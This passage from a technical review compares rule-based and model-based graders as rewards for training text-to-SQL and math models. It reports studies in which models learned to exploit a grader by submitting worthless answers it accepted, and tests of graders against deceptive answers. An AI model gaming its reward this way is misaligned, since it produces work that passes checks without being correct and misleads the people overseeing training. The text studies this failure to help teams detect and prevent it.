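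Small differences in names also cause grading problems. GPT-3.5 confused `AVG(capacity)`, which computes an average, with a separate column called `avg_capacity`. In another pair, one query searched for "Alton" among airport names and the other among airport codes. Two of three experts judged the queries different, but the graders accepted them as having the same purpose.

### Model graders as training rewards

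Two text-to-SQL projects have included a grader's output in the reward, alongside other terms. Pourreza and colleagues call the grader only when a query fails execution match. The grader can give some credit to a correct query that the comparison rejected, but it cannot catch a wrong query that matched by coincidence. Its prompt contains 12 rules, including a preference for joins over nested queries and a ban on concatenating text strings in the output. Several of these rules concern style, so a correct query written in another style may get little credit.

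They also trained a model with the grader as its only listed reward, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison.

| Reward for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | BIRD accuracy | BIRD accuracy with the right tables and columns supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Execution match only | 62.3% | 68.9% |
| Grader only | 63.8% | 69.2% |
| All rewards | 64.0% | 70.7% |

The grader's lead over execution match is 22 questions out of 1,534 in the first column and about 4 in the second, and both differences could easily be due to chance. The comparison also changes both the grading method and whether partial credit is given, since only the grader gives it. The grader normally scores only queries that fail execution match, so the "grader only" run may still have relied on execution to reward correct queries.

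*Sparks of Tabular Reasoning* uses o3-mini to sort queries into quality classes. The paper's text describes six, from "Very Bad" to "Excellent", but the prompt lists only five, omitting "Average". "Excellent" requires a perfect match with the reference, "Good" allows a grammar mistake, and "Above average" means one logical step is wrong. A query that can't run because of a misplaced comma may therefore rank above one that runs but has a faulty filter. A correct query written differently from the reference has no obvious class.

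| Rewards | Qwen, BIRD | Qwen, table questions | Llama, BIRD | Llama, table questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 9.1% | 54.3% | 8.2% | 51.7% |
| Text similarity and quality classes | 10.8% | 55.0% | 8.6% | 54.8% |
| Four rewards | 15.5% | 56.1% | 8.0% | 55.3% |

Adding the quality classes to text similarity raised all four scores, by 0.4 to 3.1 points. However, o3-mini also graded the test answers, because the researchers didn't have all the databases. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to produce answers that o3-mini grades highly. Its grading of SQL also seems far stricter than execution match. OpenAI's o1 scored only 25.4% on BIRD when graded by o3-mini, while the older GPT-4 scored 49.0% on Mini-Dev by execution match in Pei and colleagues' tests, though the questions and prompts differed.

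No published experiment on SQL or table questions seems to have changed only the grader while keeping the model, data and reward scale the same. The evidence doesn't show whether a model-based grader trains a better or worse text-to-SQL model than execution match does. A grader that does well on fixed outputs could also do worse in training, if the model learns to exploit its mistakes.

### Cost and repeatability

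A program can compare two small results in a fraction of a second, while a model-based grader needs at least one call to a language model for each verdict. Pourreza and colleagues made three passes through 8,026 questions, with six rollouts per question in each pass, for a total of about 144,000 rollouts. If 40% of those failed execution match, the grader had to score about 58,000 queries.

There are several ways to reduce the cost of grading with a model. *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning* puts several queries for a question into one call, although each query's grade may then depend on the others in the list. *Taming SQL Complexity* compares the text of the queries first and calls the model only if they don't match. The text comparison correctly graded 31 of its 77 pairs, avoiding 40% of the calls. A smaller model may also be enough. Qwen3.6-27B, which Liu and colleagues ran on their own hardware,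 cost about 1/300 as much per call as Claude Opus 4.7. Both models cost little compared with human experts, who needed about ten minutes for each pair that Zhao and colleagues gave them.

A model may also give different verdicts when it grades the same query more than once. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation* found that borderline verdicts still varied at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. The paper's scoring formula can increase this variation, because it multiplies the score by 0.8 when the grader's stated confidence is below 0.85. A perfect score drops from 100 to 80 if the confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.84.

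GRPO amplifies this kind of noise because it standardises the scores. If eight wrong queries are equally bad and the grader scores one of them slightly higher by chance, training reinforces that query as strongly as it would a single correct query among the eight. Pass-or-fail grading avoids small fluctuations in score, but the verdict on a borderline query can still change from one grading to the next.

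Calling the grading model more than once helps. *Taming SQL Complexity* calls it three times, and if the verdicts differ, it can make five calls and take the majority. This at least triples the cost and won't fix a mistake the model makes every time. Combining different models can fix some of those mistakes, but only if all the models are good. GPT-5.4 mini alone had a kappa of 0.63. When Liu and colleagues combined it with the much weaker GPT-4o mini, kappa fell to 0.57 if both models had to reject a query, and to 0.07 if one rejection was enough. A majority vote of three strong models reached 0.73, barely above the best single model. Deciding only when all three agreed raised kappa to 0.79 but left 10% of the queries for people to check, which isn't practical across all the rollouts in a training run.

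Replacing a grader's underlying model changes its verdicts even if the prompt stays the same. Kappa for ROSE fell from 0.80 with o3 to 0.70 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.64 with DeepSeek-R1. Pei and colleagues therefore report the exact model version with each score. A team that uses a commercial model as the grader in training needs to do the same, and may be unable to repeat the run once the provider withdraws that version.

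## How rules and model graders compare in precision, recall and effect on training

Several experiments in mathematics have changed only the grader, but none in SQL has. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured rule-based checkers and model graders on the same fixed set of answers, then trained models with both.

### Accuracy on a fixed set of answers

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and collected 8,000 answers from four models. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. On 1,000 examples, its labels agreed closely with two people's labels (a kappa of 0.93).

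They tested three rule-based checkers on the answers from one model with 32 billion parameters. All three averaged above 99% precision. Average recall was 86% for the simplest checker, which mainly compares strings, and 92% and 93% for the two that can parse mathematical notation. One of those two is Math-Verify, the library that Xin audited.

Recall fell from 92% to 95% on the easiest dataset to 78% to 88% on the hardest, and it was 35% to 58% on a separate set of science questions. Math-Verify also rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, probably because strong models solve problems whose answers are long and can take many forms. A checker that seems adequate at the start of training may therefore reject more correct answers as the model improves.

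Huang and colleagues also tested model graders, but only on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. A small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters had a precision of 68% and a recall of 49% on these answers. Only about one in six of them was correct, so a grader that guessed at random had a precision of 17%, and the 68% is not directly comparable with the earlier 99%. On the full set of answers from the same 32-billion-parameter model, the small grader's precision was 97.5%.

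On the full set, Math-Verify averaged 99.5% precision and 92.9% recall across the four datasets, while the small model alone averaged only 76.1% recall. A hybrid that uses the model only when Math-Verify rejects an answer averaged 98.0% precision and 95.7% recall. The hybrid accepts more of the correct answers, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from about 0.5% to 2%.

### What happened in training

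Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems. The trained model averaged 55.0% on six mathematics tests when Math-Verify alone graded answers during training, and 57.3% when the small model was added as a second check. Adding the second check increased training time by 25.7%.

Fine-tuning the small grader on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62% on the answers Math-Verify had rejected. But when the fine-tuned grader was used as a second check in training, the trained model's best score was only 55.6%.

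To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o regrade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint (saved copy of the model). After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped but GPT-4o's scores didn't, and they later fell steeply. The model had learned to submit worthless answers that the fine-tuned grader accepted. The 55.6% comes from the best checkpoint, so it leaves out most of the decline.

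The same thing happened on two other training sets, where the sound second check was general-verifier, another 1.5-billion-parameter grader. It had also given a good result on DeepScaleR (57.0%).

| Training questions | Before training | Math-Verify only | With a sound second check | With the exploited second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0% | 55.0% | 57.3% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1, harder mathematics | 41.0% | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
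| WebInstruct-Verified, science | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% |

The last row shows scores on a science test. A sound second check helped most there, where Math-Verify marked only 47% of correct answers as correct. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of two points are uncertain, but the exploited grader's reward diverged from GPT-4o's on all three training sets.

Huang and colleagues then tested graders with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. The original small grader accepted many of these too, though no model had exploited it in training. The researchers suspect that the model being trained was too weak to find the grader's faults, so one training run without exploitation doesn't show that a grader is safe. Larger graders were usually harder to fool, but size alone didn't prevent it.

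Graders that return a verdict without writing reasoning first resisted these answers much better. Huang and colleagues suggest that a deceptive answer can steer the reasoning a grader writes before its verdict. Throughout a training run with one such verdict-only grader, xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

### When the answers are harder to compare

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested graders on answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. Their Principia training set contains about 249,000 problems with answers of this kind. They compared Math-Verify with OpenAI's o3 on 200 answers where the two disagreed, 100 accepted only by Math-Verify and 100 only by o3. Two people labelled each answer and agreed on 168.

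Math-Verify was right on 5.95% of the 168 answers on which it and o3 disagreed, and o3 was right on the other 94.05%. Math-Verify accepted 93 of the 168, but people judged only five of those correct, which shows that it can wrongly accept complicated answers. The sample leaves out every answer on which both graders were right, so it doesn't measure how often Math-Verify is right in general.

Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with three graders. The table gives the model's average score on tests with complex, numerical and multiple-choice answers.

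| Grader used in training | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Math-Verify | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| general-verifier | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The grader made little difference on DeepScaleR, where most answers are short numbers. On Principia, Math-Verify gave a small gain, general-verifier left the model worse than before training, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B raised the model's score by 18.5 points. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote Principia's reference answers, which may have made it a better match for that data. That can't explain the whole result, because the effect also appears on the 2024 AIME competition, whose answers are integers. The model scored 12.5% there before training, 5.5% after training with Math-Verify, 0.4% with general-verifier and 22.7% with GPT-OSS-120B.

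General-verifier agreed with people on 83% of the disputed answers and worked well as a second check for Huang and colleagues. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect grader can seriously damage training. The cause seems more likely to be the model exploiting the grader than ordinary grading mistakes, since general-verifier often accepted deceptive answers in the tests by Huang and colleagues. However, no independent regrading during the run confirms this.

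### Why 99% precision doesn't carry over to SQL

A mathematics check compares the answer itself with the reference. If both are 135, the answer is correct, however the model got there. The same is true when a model directly answers a question about a table.

In text-to-SQL, the model's answer is a query, and execution match checks only the result of running it on one database. A wrong query can pass if it returns the same result as the correct one on that database, just as x² and 2x both equal 4 when x is 2.

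The table lists the main figures. The first five rows come from Huang and colleagues, and the next two from Aggarwal and colleagues. The SQL rows use the results from Zhu and Choi and from Pei and colleagues that were described earlier.

| Task and grader | What counts as correct | Outputs graded | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, three rule-based checkers | Matches the reference, according to GPT-4o | All answers from one model | Over 99% | 86% to 93% |
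| Mathematics, small model | Same | Same | 97.5% | 76.1% |
| Mathematics, small model | Same | Only those Math-Verify rejected | 68% | 49% |
| Mathematics, Math-Verify then small model | Same | All answers from that model | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Science, three rule-based checkers | Same | Answers from that model | 98% to 100% | 35% to 58% |
| Complex mathematical answers, Math-Verify | Matches the reference, according to people | 168 answers disputed by Math-Verify and o3 | 5% | 7% |
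| Complex mathematical answers, GPT-OSS-120B | Same | Same | 97% | 92% |
| SQL, execution match | Equivalent to the reference query, as far as VeriEQL can tell | Queries accepted while training Kimi-K2.6 | At most about 67% | Not measured |
| SQL, execution match | Right according to two experts | 585 queries, mostly mismatches | 98% | 40% |
| SQL, ROSE with o3 | Same | Same | 98% | 91% |

A precision figure means little unless the reader knows what counted as correct and which outputs were graded. Execution match has a precision of at most about 67% in one row and 98% in another, but the two rows cover different systems and questions and use different standards of correctness. VeriEQL can refute a query using invented data, while an expert may accept one that works on realistic data. Math-Verify's precision falls from over 99% to 5% because Aggarwal and colleagues graded only disputed answers.

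### The signal factor J

Precision and recall often move in opposite directions, so it helps to have one number for how well a reward separates correct rollouts from wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use Youden's index (J) in *Rate or Fate?*.

Suppose a share c of rollouts is correct and the reward is 1 or 0. A correct rollout's average reward equals the recall, and a wrong rollout's average reward equals the false-positive rate. The average over all rollouts is:

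mean = recall × c + false-positive rate × (1 − c)

GRPO subtracts this mean from every reward, which doesn't change the difference between correct and wrong rollouts. That difference is J:

J = recall − false-positive rate = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is √(mean × (1 − mean)) when rewards are 1 or 0. A correct rollout's advantage therefore exceeds a wrong one's by an average of J divided by the standard deviation.

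A perfect check has a J of 1. If J is 0, the check rewards wrong rollouts as often as correct ones and the model learns nothing useful. If J is negative, training favours wrong rollouts. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. A model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50.

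Two checks with the same J can still train a model differently. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and flipped the check's verdicts at random. In one case the check rejected 70% of correct programs, and in the other it accepted 70% of wrong ones, with no other mistakes in either case. The middle rows of the table follow from the formulas above, with c set to 12.8%, the share of test problems the model solved before training.

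| | Strict check | Lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | 70% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 70% |
| J | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mean reward | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Difference in average advantage | 1.56 | 0.68 |
| Precision | 100% | 17% |
| Accuracy after training | 16.0% | 14.6% |

The strict check separates correct and wrong programs more clearly because its rewards vary less. Its lead in practice is smaller than 1.56 to 0.68, because it would reject all eight rollouts in about 73% of groups. Training with it still produced the better model. A perfect check raised accuracy to 20.8%.

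The comparison reverses in favour of the lenient check when the model is usually right. At 90% accuracy, the same formulas give 0.68 for the strict check and 1.76 for the lenient one. False positives therefore do the most harm on questions the model rarely gets right, and false negatives on questions it usually gets right. Rad and colleagues say their result supports their formula for late training, but that formula favours the lenient check. A better explanation is that their model was still wrong most of the time.

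Their theory predicts that when J is above 0, random errors slow learning, but a model given enough time should still reach the same accuracy as with a perfect check. In their runs, accuracy after two passes through the data was 18.6% with a J of 0.7, 13.4% with a J of 0, and almost 0% with a J of −0.1. The runs were too short to show whether models trained with noisy checks would eventually match one trained with a perfect check.

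### Random errors and errors a model can learn

J is a good guide only when errors are random, meaning every wrong rollout has the same chance of passing and every correct one the same chance of failing. Real checks make systematic errors that depend on what the model wrote, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid them.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on long decimal sums, which a program can always check correctly. They added errors to this check and used it to train two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false negatives had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever made the check reject correct answers.

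Systematic false positives did more damage. In one test, the check accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, as a numeric tolerance set too wide would. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so almost every rollout got the same reward, and accuracy leveled off below what normal training reached.

When Egashira and colleagues tolerated errors on only one side of the right answer, the check accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided check, but the models ended up less accurate. The researchers suggest that the one-sided tolerance taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Choosing between the two checks by their false-positive rate before training would therefore have favored the worse one.

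In other tests, the check accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6% with a perfect check, 64.3% with one rewarded word and 0.6% with another. The first word usually appeared in answers with sound working, while the second came with a habit that produced wrong answers.

Egashira and colleagues measure a feature's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that rollouts with that feature would get from a perfect check. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, so a perfect check would give them +1 each and the others −1. If a feature appears in three correct rollouts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (3 − 1) / 4, or +0.5. Rewarding that feature also rewards many correct rollouts, so accuracy tends to stall. If the feature appears in one correct rollout and three wrong ones, the value is −0.5, and rewarding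 it can ruin the model. A rare feature with a negative value tends to disappear before the model can exploit it.

Gupta and Joshi also conclude in their survey that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. They list exceptions to the rule that random errors do little harm. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, although the resulting J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if training stops after a fixed number of steps, or if a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

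In SQL, many coincidental matches depend on the data behind one question. A model can't easily reproduce them on other questions, so they may behave more like random errors. This fits Zhu and Choi's finding that the share of accepted queries that VeriEQL refuted, 32.8% on average, didn't rise during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), where incomplete tests of Python programs inflated the training reward but didn't affect accuracy on new problems.

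Other SQL errors are easy to repeat, such as leaving out a final `DISTINCT` when the check compares sets, or copying a common mistake from the reference queries. These errors deserve attention first, even if they cause only a small share of the false positives at the start of training.

### When a second check helps on SQL

The hybrid from Huang and colleagues could be adapted to SQL by having a model grade only the queries that fail execution match. The model could then accept correct queries that return a different tied row, order the columns differently or follow another reasonable reading of the question. It could also accept correct queries that failed because the reference was wrong, as long as it can overrule the reference.

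A model grader that checks only the answers the rules reject, like the one Pourreza and colleagues added to their reward, can't remove a wrong query that execution match has already accepted. This hardly matters in mathematics, where the rules accept very few wrong answers, but in SQL such a grader may leave most of the false positives in place.

Suppose 300 of a model's 1,000 rollouts are correct. Execution match accepts 180 of the correct ones and 60 of the 700 wrong ones. The model grader then checks the remaining 120 correct and 640 wrong rollouts, and accepts 80% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones.

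| | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision | Recall | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution match | 180 | 60 | 75% | 60% | 0.51 |
| Execution match, then grader | 276 | 92 | 75% | 92% | 0.79 |

Of the queries that execution match rejects, the grader accepts 96 correct ones and 32 wrong ones. J rises a lot, but precision stays at 75% because 75% of these added queries are correct. Precision would rise only if the grader were more precise on the rejected queries than execution match is on the ones it accepts.

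Suppose the team has already corrected the references and chosen a suitable comparison for each question, so execution match accepts 294 of the 300 correct queries. The same grader would recover about five more but still add 32 wrong ones, lowering precision from 83% to 76% and J from 0.89 to 0.86. A second check of this kind is therefore worthwhile only when execution match rejects many correct queries, which the team can find out by checking a sample of rejected queries.

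The second check has to examine accepted queries to remove the wrong ones. VeriEQL, hidden copies of the database and the final step of ROSE all do this. These checks can raise precision, but they will also reject some correct queries. A team could use one check for rejected queries and another for accepted ones.

No published training run seems to have isolated the effect of either arrangement with a model grader on SQL. High agreement between a grader and people on fixed queries doesn't establish how the grader would affect training. Gupta and Joshi note that xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed answers but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

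### Auditing a reward during training

A team can measure its own reward by grading a sample of the rollouts that the reward has scored:

1. Save a large batch of rollouts from the current model, with the verdict on each.
2. Draw one random sample from the accepted rollouts and another from the rejected ones, taking no more than one rollout per question in each sample.
3. Have two people grade each sampled rollout without seeing the verdict. Agree beforehand on what counts as correct, and have a third person settle disagreements.
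4. Calculate precision from the accepted sample. Combine both samples to estimate recall, the false-positive rate and J.
5. Repeat with new rollouts during training and at the end.

Sampling accepted and rejected rollouts separately ensures that there are enough of each to grade, even if the check accepts only a few. Taking one rollout per question avoids counting nearly the same mistake several times. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Xin that found a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors on eight rollouts for the same question. At that correlation, eight rollouts give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

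People who grade SQL need access to the database, and preferably to other databases with the same schema. They should judge each query against the question and its notes instead of assuming that the reference is right, or the audit will miss mistakes in the reference. A language model can do some of the grading if the team first checks its labels against human labels, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. It should be a different model from the one that supplies the reward.

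Suppose the check accepted 4,000 of the 10,000 rollouts in an early batch and rejected the other 6,000. The team grades 200 of each and finds that 170 of the accepted rollouts and 10 of the rejected ones are correct. The check's precision is 170/200, or 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 89%.

To estimate recall, the results from each sample must be scaled to the size of the group it represents, because the two groups differ in size. The batch has about 85% × 4,000 = 3,400 correct rollouts among those accepted and 5% × 6,000 = 300 among those rejected, so recall is 3,400/3,700, or 92%. The 95% interval for the share of rejected rollouts that are correct is about 3% to 9%. Combining the ends of this interval with those of the interval for accepted rollouts gives a cautious range for recall of 86% to 96%.

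About 600 of the accepted rollouts and 5,700 of the rejected ones are wrong, so the false-positive rate is 600/6,300, or 9.5%, and J is about 0.82. Simply pooling the 400 graded rollouts would give 14%, because the sample contains too large a share of accepted rollouts.

The team repeats the audit later in training, when the check accepts 7,000 of 10,000 rollouts. 150 of the 200 accepted rollouts they audit are correct, as are 6 of the 200 rejected ones.

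| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts accepted by the check | 40% | 70% |
| Rollouts actually correct | 37% | 53% |
| Precision | 85% | 75% |
| Recall | 92% | 98% |
| False-positive rate | 9.5% | 38% |
| J | 0.82 | 0.61 |

The acceptance rate has risen by 30 points, but accuracy has risen by only 16. Precision has fallen by 10 points (95% interval about 2 to 18), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The false-positive rate has quadrupled, which a team can miss much more easily if it tracks only precision.

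An audit early in training can't show how often a grader will err once the model has improved. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without a reference answer that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models, but only 17% from strong ones. They recommend publishing a check's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

The team should also read the 50 wrong rollouts that the check accepted in the late sample. If most of them leave out `DISTINCT` or return an empty result, the model has probably learned a habit that the check rewards, and the team should fix the comparison or the training questions before continuing. If the mistakes have nothing in common, the team would do better to start by testing accepted queries on more databases.
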